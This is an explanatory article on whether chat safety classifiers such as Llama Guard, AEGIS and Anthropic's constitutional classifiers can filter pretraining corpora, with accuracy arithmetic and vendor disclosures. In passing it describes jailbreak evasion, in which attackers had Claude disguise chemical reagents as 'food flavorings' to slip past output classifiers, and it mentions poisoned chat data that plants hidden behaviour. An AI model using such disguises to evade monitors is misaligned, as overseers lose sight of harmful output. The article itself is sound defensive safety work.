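# Using chat safety classifiers to filter pretraining documents

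## How chat safety classifiers and pretraining filters work

A chat safety classifier is a model that labels messages to and from a chatbot as harmful or harmless. Companies use these classifiers to block dangerous requests and replies. Developers use a pretraining filter much earlier, before they train a language model. The filter scores the web pages, books, papers and code they plan to train on, and they leave out the documents that score as harmful. Because both tools sort text into harmful and harmless, some developers also use a chat classifier to filter pretraining data, or build their pretraining filter by the same method.

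### Why developers filter before training

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, usually billions, that determine its predictions) until it predicts well across a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens from about 410 million web documents, and then on another 50 billion tokens of selected material. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, then shapes how the model responds, including which questions it refuses.

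Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. The blog post accompanying EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes refusal training and input filters as ways of suppressing knowledge that can work only when users reach the model through an interface the developer monitors. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it without being monitored. In the paper itself, O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning undid existing safeguards. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. Similarly, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic write in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that methods for erasing knowledge from a trained model can struggle to remove all of it without damaging other abilities.

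O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Much scientific text is also dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate work but could help someone cause harm. Chen and colleagues call it an open question how precisely a filter can separate the two.

### One call to a guard model

A guard model is a classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that labels a user's prompt or a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard shows the mechanism. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, made it by fine-tuning the smallest version of Llama 2, Meta's general-purpose language model. For each verdict, the software around the model assembles one long prompt:

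1. An instruction sets the task, which is to check for unsafe content either in the user's messages or in the chatbot's. Meta uses the same weights for both tasks and changes only this wording.
2. The policy follows. It has six numbered categories, among them violence and hate, illegal weapons, and criminal planning. For each one it lists what a chatbot should not do, such as assist or encourage, and what it may do, such as discuss.
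3. Then comes the conversation, between two markers, with each message labelled "User" or "Agent".
4. A last instruction fixes the format of the answer. The first line must read "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line must give the codes of the violated categories.

In Inan and colleagues' example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the user's message "safe" and the chatbot's reply "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning.

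Developers can also get a score from that one-word answer. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick one. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token for Llama Guard, so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" works as a score between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system treats anything above it as unsafe. To get a score for a single category, a developer can leave only that category in the policy.

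*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of Llama Guard that Meta shrank to run on phones. The guard task needs only 20 of the 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary (the two verdicts, the category numbers and a few symbols), so the researchers cut the rest from the output layer.

Inan and colleagues took the opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected and generated replies with a Llama model. Meta's in-house red team, staff who probe models for failures, then labeled the results. The resulting dataset has 13,997 annotated prompts and responses and contains no web pages, books or papers. Inan and colleagues used three quarters of it for fine-tuning.

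### How Anthropic makes a constitutional classifier

Anthropic developed its constitutional classifiers to stop users from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from Claude. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that describes forbidden and permitted content. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. The full chemical-weapons constitution forbids content about acquiring, producing and weaponising the most dangerous agents. Its list of permitted content is much longer and includes school chemistry, the behaviour of household cleaners and water purification.

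Sharma and colleagues then generate the training data with a "helpful-only" model, one that hasn't been trained to refuse. The model writes questions across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. They discard accidental refusals, translate and paraphrase the examples to get more of them, and add ordinary harmless queries and answers. They fine-tune two classifiers on this data. The input classifier classifies the user's message by predicting the next token, much as Llama Guard does. The output classifier updates its score after every token of the chatbot's reply, so the system can stop the reply partway.

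Sharma and colleagues found that including synthetic data generated from the rules for permitted, harmless content improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%. As a last step, they looked for the pair of thresholds that caught the most harmful material without raising false alarms on ordinary multi-turn conversations by more than 0.5%, along with limits on two other sets of user queries. Because these thresholds were chosen for chat traffic, a developer who uses such a classifier on web pages has to choose the threshold again.

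Developers outside Anthropic have also used this recipe. *HaloGuard 1.0* is an openly released input classifier whose developers fixed a constitution before generating any synthetic examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) contrasts this with the usual guard model, for which developers collect data first and sort it into broad categories later, and argues that a list of categories cannot define the boundary between harmful assistance and legitimate discussion. This slightly overstates the difference, since Llama Guard's policy also specifies what a chatbot may do. The firmer difference is that Meta's staff applied their policy to existing messages, whereas a constitution determines which training examples are generated.

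*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes Anthropic's newer system, in which a probe that needs very little compute checks Claude's internal activations during every exchange. It escalates suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation together. The extra compute fell from 23.7% to about 1%. Much of that reduction comes from reusing calculations that Claude performs anyway while it answers. A corpus filter has no such calculations to reuse, because no chatbot is answering while it runs.

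### How a pretraining filter works

In the simplest version of the procedure, described by Chen and colleagues, a classifier scores every document in the corpus for harmfulness, the developer removes those above a threshold, and pretraining starts from scratch on the rest. To test whether filtering worked, researchers train a second model on the unfiltered corpus and compare the two on both the knowledge they wanted to remove and the knowledge they wanted to keep. Training even a modest model twice is expensive, which is one reason experiments often use a harmless subject in place of the dangerous one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), for example, reports attempts to keep a model from learning medicine while preserving its knowledge of biology.

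Filtering hundreds of millions of documents requires a classifier that uses little compute or a way to skip most of the documents, and O'Brien and colleagues used both. They compiled a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from papers behind WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that serves as a proxy for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. A simple text search passed every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining corpus. In the fuller version of the pipeline, the remaining documents went to ModernBERT, a small text classifier that they had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. If a document was too long, they split it into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. The pipeline added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

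O'Brien and colleagues set their ModernBERT threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the second, smaller batch of training text. The threshold is better understood as a cutoff in a ranking of documents. It would look very low if the score were read as a probability of harm.

### Measuring a classifier's accuracy

Suppose that a corpus holds 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are harmful, and that a filter sorts them as follows. The numbers are invented.

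| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless documents | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter catches, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful, 900 of 2,880, or 31%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter removes, 1,980 of 99,000, or 2%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 0.46, which is closer to the lower of the two.

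The filter's precision is only 31%, despite its 2% false-positive rate, because harmful documents are rare. Their share of the corpus, called the base rate, is 1% here. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless documents, the same filter catches 900 harmful documents and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones, which raises its precision to 98% and its F1 to 0.94. Published tests of safety classifiers often contain a far larger share of harmful items than a web corpus does, so their F1 scores overstate how well a filter would perform on web text.

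False-positive rates transfer better, though only between similar kinds of text. On Meta's internal English test, according to Fedorov and colleagues, the full-sized Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of 0.939 with a false-positive rate of 4%. That is respectable for a chatbot, but a filter with the same rate would discard about 16 million of 410 million mostly harmless documents. The rate might also change. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one.

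The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* shows the same dependence in the opposite direction. It caught 98% of the target documents in a test set, with a precision of 44%. Those figures imply that it flagged roughly 69% of the harmless documents in the test, but it flagged only 8.4% of all documents in the real pretraining corpus. The harmless test documents were hard cases, largely biology papers, rewritten versions of them, and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged.

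Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, so the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a developer may care more about one than the other. In *DETER*, an experiment that also targets medicine, the threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. The researchers instead removed the highest-scoring documents until they had taken out 20% of all tokens, citing earlier evidence that a model learns the subject quickly when even a few documents remain.

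Safety classifiers can also flag harmless text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 pretraining documents that a safety classifier had scored as severe. The audit confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. Typical errors included domain-registration records, advertising spam, safety data sheets and source code. The researchers still used a low threshold because they left flagged documents in the corpus and attached written reflections to them, so a false positive only added an unnecessary reflection. The same errors would do much more damage if a developer deleted flagged documents, because the corpus would lose benign text.

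Because precision and recall depend on the threshold, researchers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises both across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1.

### Four ways to repurpose a chat classifier

Using the classifier unchanged takes the least work. The developer keeps its weights and policy, inputs a document in place of a chat message, and takes the score, as in corpus pipelines that run NVIDIA's AEGIS guard model. The policy still describes what a chatbot should and should not do, so it may not suit documents such as encyclopedia articles.

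Rewriting the policy changes the question the classifier answers without changing its weights. Llama Guard was trained to support this. During fine-tuning, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the example's label to "safe", so that the model learned to rely on the policy in its prompt. On a moderation test from OpenAI, whose categories differ from Meta's, Llama Guard's AUPRC rose from 0.837 with its own policy to 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and to 0.872 when the prompt also included a few examples of each category. The gain is modest, and the test consists of short prompts.

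A developer with labelled documents can also continue training the chat classifier on them, which changes its weights. Starting from a guard model may help because it has already been trained to recognize harmful content. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to match a plain Llama 2 trained on all of it. This advantage may not carry over from conversations to documents.

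In recipe reuse, the developer follows the method used to build a chat classifier, writing rules and training a new classifier on labelled harmful and harmless text, then uses it only on the corpus. Chen and colleagues trained a small model this way with Anthropic's constitutional method, and filtering with it lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Their classifier shares only a method with the ones that guard Claude, so the results are weak evidence of how Llama Guard or Anthropic's own chat classifiers would perform on the same documents. The ModernBERT classifier in *Deep Ignorance* falls outside all four groups because O'Brien and colleagues trained it on documents from the start. Repurposed chat classifiers have to compete with filters of this kind.

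## How classifying a document differs from classifying a chat turn

Unlike a filter trained on documents, a chat classifier wasn't trained on the kind of text it has to label. It was trained on messages between a user and a chatbot, which differ from web pages in length and in other ways. The same paragraph can deserve one label in a chat and another in a pretraining corpus.

### Speakers and intent

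Inan and colleagues had Llama Guard's annotators label the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply separately in each training example, because users mostly ask for help and chatbots mostly provide it. They had a Llama model write both cooperative and refusing replies, so a reply's label depends heavily on whether the chatbot did what the user wanted. In the dataset, 7,228 prompts are safe but only 6,550 replies are, so at least 678 safe prompts received an unsafe reply. A document contains no request for anyone to comply with or refuse.

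Some chat rules also depend on what the other person has revealed. Under Llama Guard's self-harm rules, if someone expresses an intention to hurt themselves, any reply without links to health resources is inappropriate, even if it is entirely supportive. A charity's website may contain the same supportive words without replying to anyone in particular, so it is unclear how the rule would apply. Nvidia's policy for AEGIS, its further-trained version of Llama Guard, forbids confessions of crimes. A confession in a chat may come from someone who is about to act, but confessions on the web turn up in memoirs and court reports, which a developer has little reason to delete.

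An author may write about a harm to promote it or merely to discuss it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by this distinction and trained a filter on the labeled pages. Most of the filter's false positives were what they call reporting pages, which recount a hateful or violent act without endorsing it. Since even a filter trained on web pages confuses reporting with endorsement, a classifier trained on chats probably will too.

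### Forbidden help and absorbed knowledge

Chat policies mostly forbid helping or urging someone to do harm. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities, defines each physical hazard on its published list as model responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" acts such as violent crime or the creation of CBRN weapons.

A developer who wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model has to predict what the model would learn from a text. The author's motives hardly matter, since a model can learn the same chemistry from a safety manual and from a terrorist's notes. O'Brien and colleagues labelled documents about biology by their content, whoever wrote them and for whatever purpose. They prompted a large Llama model to flag any document that matched at least one item on a list of topics, to flag borderline texts, and to lean towards flagging technical text about COVID.

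A document's contents only roughly indicate what a model will learn from it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* points out that some text improves a model's abilities in a subject without containing knowledge of it, and some text containing that knowledge has little effect. The paper's results suggest that contents are still a good enough guide in practice, at least for medicine.

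The two tasks are closer for hate speech and pornography. A developer filtering these out also cares about tone and attitude, because the model may pick them up. A chat policy against slurs or explicit sex therefore covers much of the text that a corpus filter should remove.

### An example: a page about a gas attack

Suppose a corpus contains a history page about a poison-gas attack in the First World War. The page gives the date and place, describes the cloud drifting over the trenches, reports the casualties and quotes a letter from a soldier who watched his friends die. It ends with the treaty that later banned such weapons. A developer could judge this page under Nvidia's policy.

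The policy's weapons category forbids helping or encouraging people to own or use chemical weapons, including by giving instructions. The page does neither, but the category explicitly permits only discussion of firearms, so it doesn't explicitly permit the page either. The violence category permits discussion of historical events involving violence, which fits the page, but forbids vivid violent description that discomforts the reader, which fits the soldier's letter. The policy also has a "Needs Caution" category for generally toxic or immoral text, and a privacy category that, read literally, covers any mention of a person's name. A sensible human annotator would probably call the page safe, but the policy has no rule for deciding which clause to follow when they conflict.

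The format adds another difficulty because the developer has to put the page where a user's message normally goes, under an instruction to check the user's messages for unsafe content. Nvidia trained the model only to classify prompts because its annotators had labelled whole dialogues instead of single turns. The classifier would therefore process the history page as a user's message to a chatbot.

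The chemical-weapons constitution that Sharma and colleagues wrote is one rule about technical knowledge. It permits "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons," so the history page stays in the corpus, and the letter makes no difference. If a paragraph about the factory gave real production details, the page would have to be removed, however sober its prose.

A classifier may also miss a dangerous document because it reads as harmless. A few paragraphs from an old chemistry paper might list quantities and conditions, refer to the product only by a number, and contain no mention of victims or weapons and no encouragement. Nvidia's policy forbids instructions for making chemical weapons, but a classifier could apply that clause only if it recognised the product. Its training would help little with this. Even in the larger Llama Guard dataset, only 222 of the 13,997 replies fall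 under guns and illegal weapons, a category that covers far more than chemistry.

The knowledge rule clearly covers the methods passage if the product is a restricted chemical, but applying the rule still takes expertise. Sharma and colleagues attribute their classifiers' many false alarms on the hardest chemistry questions to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry. They found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of robustness. Corpus filters have to use little compute, so they are usually small, and a developer may write the right rule but have to use a classifier that can't apply it.

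A broad knowledge rule can also remove harmless history. O'Brien and colleagues sampled a few documents that their classifier had removed from the second batch of training text, including a Wikipedia page about a college basketball tournament that COVID cut short and a news report on oil prices during the pandemic. Neither contains any virology. The classifier seems to have learned to associate the pandemic with danger, even though its developers trained it on documents.

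### Documents that mix subjects and genres

A chat message is usually short and about one thing, while a web page may cover several topics. For example, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* includes a sample article on growing vegetables in water that is mostly about saving water and energy but mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A developer who wants to remove medical text but has only one label for the whole page must either keep the medical sentence or discard the gardening text with it.

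The paper gives an example of why a passing mention can matter. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, trained on English documents that occasionally included a short French phrase, and researchers could still get it to produce some basic French. A model might similarly pick up hazardous facts from scattered sentences in otherwise harmless pages.

In their follow-up paper on constitutional classifiers, Sharma and colleagues give each chat exchange a single label. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless words and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the classifier towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. The researchers changed the training so that the classifier could score the opening low and still give a high score when the harm appeared. Someone training a document classifier on whole-document labels faces the same problem and could use the same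 solution.

Anthropic's output classifier and O'Brien and colleagues' filter both act on a high score anywhere in a text, so a longer text has more chances to trigger a false alarm.

Genre also causes errors. Mendu and colleagues note that existing moderation tools target sentences and handle long pages poorly. Many documents also take forms that chat safety datasets lack, and even filters trained on documents can misclassify unfamiliar forms. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English, and it removed a set of English-French translation exercises, apparently because one sentence concerned drought monitoring. Most of the material it removed from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, was probably harmless too, including a question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

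### What a wrong flag costs

In a chat, a wrong flag means a refused answer, which the user sees at once. The user may rephrase or complain, so chat developers work hard to avoid wrong flags. Anthropic reports that its newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real use. In their experiments, Sharma and colleagues set most thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

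Wrongly flagging a document in a corpus removes some training text, and developers can tolerate many more of these errors than in chat. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a stricter filter that removed everything their blocklist caught, about one pretraining document in twelve, deliberately removing too much in order to miss less. They saw no loss of general ability in the model. A chatbot that refused one message in twelve would be close to unusable. A developer who moves a classifier from chat to a corpus will therefore often want a far lower threshold, in a range where chat developers have had little reason to check its accuracy.

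The harmless text that such a filter removes is unlikely to be spread evenly over the corpus. In the second batch of training text, most of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed came from Semantic Scholar, a collection of research papers, or from general web pages. The research papers were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology. To keep the share of scientific text roughly constant, they replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had passed. A loss confined to one specialty might not show up in a test of general ability, so their reassuring result doesn't show that over-filtering is harmless.

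A chat classifier has to return a result while the user waits, whereas a developer can run a corpus filter, read a sample of what it removed, change the threshold and run it again before training starts. After training, the filter's mistakes are harder to fix, because the developer has already trained the model on any documents it missed. Anthropic can update a chat classifier without retraining Claude.

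### Signals that only a conversation provides

Anthropic's newer constitutional classifiers rely partly on having both sides of a conversation, which a standalone document lacks. Attackers had learned to make Claude disguise its replies, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings." Anthropic explains that such a reply looks harmless unless it is read with the message that set up the code. The company therefore replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges a reply in light of the prompt.

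Sharma and colleagues tested the change by paying people to attack both systems. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in 226,000 on the newer one, about half the rate. Two vulnerabilities are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, though the researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much.

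A web page has no prompt to compare it with. A developer could supply the site's name or the page title, but neither would explain a private code the way the user's message does. The missing prompt probably matters less for a corpus than for a chatbot, because the exchange classifier's advantage came from catching deliberate attempts to evade detection, and most people who write web pages want their readers to understand them.

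Context can also show that flagged text is harmless. Anthropic describes a classifier for conversations about nuclear topics that flagged some ordinary discussions of current events. Reviewing several flagged conversations together then correctly identified these discussions as harmless. A news article has no surrounding conversations to review, though it usually provides more background than a chat message.

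The other kind of information comes from inside the chatbot. Anthropic's probe uses Claude's activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. When the probe escalates an exchange to the larger classifier, the final score combines both results, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. Sharma and colleagues found that the two made different mistakes and worked better together than either did alone.

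A pretraining filter can't use this signal because it runs before the model it is meant to protect has been trained. A developer could run the documents through another model instead. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used Google's Gemma 2 this way to label a sample of text, then trained a smaller classifier on the labels because running Gemma on the entire corpus would have taken far too much compute. Gemma's activations show how it represents a passage, which is useful for finding medical text, but they can't show how a chatbot is responding to a suspicious request, because there is no request.

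### Reasons to expect transfer

A document has no speakers, but it often resembles a chatbot's reply because both explain something in continuous prose. Anthropic's first output classifier scored replies without the user's message, which is close to what a corpus filter does. Anthropic reports that its first system cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. That system also included an input classifier, so the result doesn't show how much harm is recognisable from the reply alone. Attackers had to disguise Claude's output to get past the output classifier, which suggests that undisguised harmful text was often recognisable without the prompt.

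The harm categories overlap too. Llama Guard's policy has counterparts for four of the five categories that Mendu and colleagues use for web pages: hate and violence, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. It has none for ideological harm, which includes misinformation. Constitutional classifiers are much narrower. Sharma and colleagues put counterfeiting and computer viruses on the harmless list for their chemical-weapons classifier because it was meant to catch only chemical weapons. A developer who ran it unchanged on a corpus would need other filters for other harms.

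Guard models also begin with some knowledge of documents. Meta had pretrained Llama 2, the model behind Llama Guard, on a large amount of public text, including web pages. Sharma and colleagues' experiments suggest that this pretraining is valuable. When they built the same classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the version that had only been pretrained worked best. They suspect that chat training gives a model its own idea of harm, for instance that any discussion of explosives is dangerous, which conflicts with the rules they want it to apply. This is a reason to train a new document filter from a pretrained model rather than reuse a finished guard model, which may have learned similar ideas of harm from its chat data.

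Many chat policies already allow news and educational content. Nvidia's permits discussion of historical discrimination, sex education for schools and general information about drugs. It also permits information about how drugs are manufactured, as long as it doesn't include step-by-step instructions. That clause depends on how much detail a text contains, and a developer could use it in a corpus policy almost unchanged.

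In the model card for AEGIS, Nvidia suggests using it to classify toxicity in "any text content such as pre-training data," although the company trained it on about 11,000 prompts and responses. Using a chat classifier this way is most plausible for toxicity, because toxic text often contains openly hateful or obscene words. It is much less plausible for technical knowledge, where a dangerous passage may contain no alarming words.

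## What developers and toolmakers say they use to filter training text

Most public evidence about how companies filter pretraining data consists of a sentence or two in the reports they publish with their models. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 reports on English language models and sorted the methods for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data into eight groups. Some developers use lists of banned words or blocked websites, and others keep only documents that resemble a trusted collection. The paper lists four model families, including Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, as using toxicity classifiers. The classifiers it names are built to detect profanity, hate speech or abusive comments, and none is a guard model. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for ten models, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

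Google's descriptions of its filtering have become vaguer. In a 2024 report on Gemma, Google wrote that it had used "heuristics and model-based classifiers" to remove harmful or low-quality content. The corresponding sentence in its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions only "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data.

A sentence like this is fairly good evidence that the developer filtered its data, since a false claim would be risky and former employees could contradict it. But it is very weak evidence that the filter worked, because a developer with a poor filter could honestly write the same thing.

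### OpenAI's Moderation API

OpenAI has given the clearest statement that a company used a chat safety tool on a pretraining corpus. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model, OpenAI writes that it used "our Moderation API and safety classifiers" to remove training data that could contribute to harmful content or information hazards, including child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) content. The Moderation API checks text for harmful content, and developers commonly use it to screen chat messages. OpenAI also ran its "existing moderation model" on transcripts of users' speech and GPT-4o's replies, so it apparently used the same classifier, or a closely related one, on both the corpus and the conversations.

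In the card, OpenAI doesn't specify which tool it used for which harm. It may have used the Moderation API for hate and violence and a separate classifier for CBRN. OpenAI also doesn't report its thresholds, how much of the corpus it removed, how it scored documents much longer than a chat message, or whether it built the "safety classifiers" for chats or for documents.

OpenAI describes the filter only as an additional layer of defence. It writes that most of its effective testing and mitigation happens after pretraining, because filtering the data "alone cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms." This is plausible, since a filter makes one decision about a document and can't take into account who will later ask about its contents. But the card doesn't compare the model with one trained on unfiltered text, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the filter helps.

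A year later OpenAI released two open-weight models, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company writes that it filtered their pretraining data, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by "reusing the CBRN pre-training filters" from GPT-4o. The phrase suggests that OpenAI already had a separate set of CBRN filters and applied them to a new corpus. If so, gpt-oss is not an example of using a chat classifier to filter documents. GPT-4o's text data ended in October 2023 and gpt-oss has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so the filters probably processed some text newer than anything in GPT-4o's corpus. OpenAI doesn't report whether it rechecked their accuracy.

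*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study of how dangerous gpt-oss could become if maliciously fine-tuned, reports that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. This would make it hard to attribute any unusual lack of knowledge about dangerous biology in gpt-oss to the filters.

OpenAI's later descriptions are less specific. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI still mentions "a combination of our Moderation API and safety classifiers," but its only example of excluded content is explicit material such as sexual content involving a minor. In the GPT-5.6 preview card, OpenAI mentions only "safety classifiers" and says they help "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful content, whereas the GPT-5 card said "prevent." The card for GPT-5.6's general release also leaves out the Moderation API. For its newest flagship, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI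 Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety."

OpenAI may have stopped using the Moderation API on training data, or someone may have just shortened the sentence. The 2024 card is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI did for GPT-4o, but weaker evidence of what it does now.

### How NeMo Curator runs AEGIS on documents

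Nvidia publishes instructions for filtering text with a safety classifier in *Distributed Data Classification*, a guide to part of NeMo Curator, its software library for preparing large text collections for model training. The guide lists ten classifiers that sort documents by properties such as subject, quality or educational value. Only one of them, AEGIS, looks for harmful content. The guide shows that any developer with suitable hardware can use AEGIS without modifying it, but it doesn't name a model whose training text was filtered this way.

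With the default settings, the pipeline works as follows:

1. The library loads the documents, each with an identifier and a text field.
2. It cuts each text to 6,000 characters and places it in a Llama Guard prompt that contains Nvidia's policy.
3. AEGIS, which accepts up to 4,096 tokens at a time, generates its verdict.
4. The software converts the verdict into a label and stores it with the document. The label is "safe," a code from O1 to O13 for one of the policy's categories, or "unknown."
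5. If the developer has filled in a setting called `filter_by`, the library removes every document whose label isn't on that list. The setting is empty by default, so the library labels documents but removes none.

In step 2, a document takes the place of a user's message. According to Nvidia's code reference page *nemo_curator.stages.text.classifiers.aegis_utils*, the function that builds the prompt accepts a single piece of text, named "message," and has no field for a title, web address or document type. The sample code on the model card places its input directly after the word "User."

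The 6,000-character limit is roughly a thousand English words. If the history page about a gas attack were longer than that and gave production details near the end, AEGIS wouldn't receive them. Nvidia documents the settings in *nemo_curator.stages.text.classifiers.aegis* without giving a reason for the limit, but the 4,096 tokens have to hold the long policy as well as the document. A developer can raise the limit a little or split long documents into pieces, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their ModernBERT filter. Each extra piece requires another run of a model with seven billion weights.

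In the guide, Nvidia warns that AEGIS is "significantly slower" than the library's other classifiers because it generates its answer one token at a time. Most of the others are small encoder models, which assign a label without generating text. They can also share one tokenised copy of each document, which AEGIS can't use because it splits text into tokens differently.

The `filter_by` setting lists what to keep. Nvidia's example keeps documents labelled "safe" or "O13," the code for "Needs Caution." Without O13 on the list, the library would also remove text that AEGIS flags as merely immoral or in poor taste. Because "unknown" isn't on the list, the example also removes documents for which the software couldn't extract a verdict. On the settings page, Nvidia recommends saving the raw answers for debugging when "unknown" appears often in a dataset.

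A developer would usually want a different threshold for a corpus than for a chatbot, but the AEGIS settings include no threshold or score column. The developer can choose which categories to keep and switch between two versions, Defensive and Permissive. Finer control requires custom code that reads the probability of the word "unsafe," as Inan and colleagues did with Llama Guard.

The same page documents Instruction Data Guard, a tool built on AEGIS that looks for examples attackers have planted in chat training data to give a model hidden bad behaviour. It does return a score. Nvidia warns that it produces false positives and that nobody has validated it on languages other than English, and advises developers to check 3 to 20 flagged samples by hand. The settings page has no similar advice for running AEGIS on documents, where it would be at least as useful.

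### What Nvidia tested AEGIS on

According to the model card, Nvidia trained AEGIS on about 10,800 items, each a single user prompt or a dialogue of one or more turns. The prompts came from a dataset Anthropic collected to train harmless chatbots, Mistral 7B (a small open-weight model) wrote the replies, and people labelled the items.

Nvidia then tested AEGIS on four datasets, none of which consists of web pages, books or papers. One of them, SimpleSafetyTests, is a short list of dangerous prompts. AEGIS labelled all of them correctly, against 87% for the original Llama Guard. Since every prompt on the list is harmful, a classifier that flagged everything would also score 100%. The other three tests also contain harmless items:

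| Test set | Llama Guard F1 | AEGIS F1 | Llama Guard AUPRC | AEGIS AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own test set | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.930 | 0.941 |
| ToxicChat | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.664 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation test | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.845 | 0.844 |

On Nvidia's test, F1 rose by 0.23 while AUPRC rose by only 0.011. F1 depends on the threshold, while AUPRC depends only on how the classifier ranks the items. Nvidia's extra training therefore seems mainly to have moved the line between safe and unsafe to where Nvidia's annotators would draw it. On OpenAI's test, whose annotators followed a different policy, AEGIS ranked the items about as well as Llama Guard, but its F1 was lower.

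OpenAI's Moderation API has the same problem to a greater degree. On Nvidia's test set it had an AUPRC of 0.895 but an F1 of 0.34, so it ranked the items well but its threshold was very badly suited to Nvidia's purposes. (OpenAI may have improved the service since.) If the best threshold can shift this much between two collections of short chat-style text, it may shift further between chat and web pages. This matters particularly for NeMo Curator, which gives developers only the final label, so they can't adjust the threshold.

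### Developers who describe their own filters

China Mobile, a telecommunications company, has published more than most developers about how it prepared its training text. In *JT-Safe*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2025) describe a model with 35 billion weights that the company pretrained on 6.2 trillion tokens. They discuss the guard models Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen-Guard as protection for chatbots, and argue that such outside controls can't fix problems that come from the pretraining data.

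Feng and colleagues filtered their corpus with what they call a safety filtering model, which removes pornography, politics, illegal content and advertising, among other things. Nvidia's policy for AEGIS has no category for politics or advertising, so a company couldn't use AEGIS unchanged to remove them. Feng and colleagues don't explain how they trained their filter or how accurate it is. They may have started from a guard model or trained the filter from scratch.

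China Mobile also used a safety model to add notes on possible safety risks to documents, alongside details such as the date, author and source, so that the language model would learn to associate certain kinds of text with danger. Wrongly annotating a document does less damage than wrongly deleting it, as with the reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

On safety and trustworthiness benchmarks, the finished model scored 1.79% better on average than a Qwen model of similar size. Feng and colleagues had also added the context notes, increased the amount of text about industry and changed the later training, so the improvement can't be credited to the filter.

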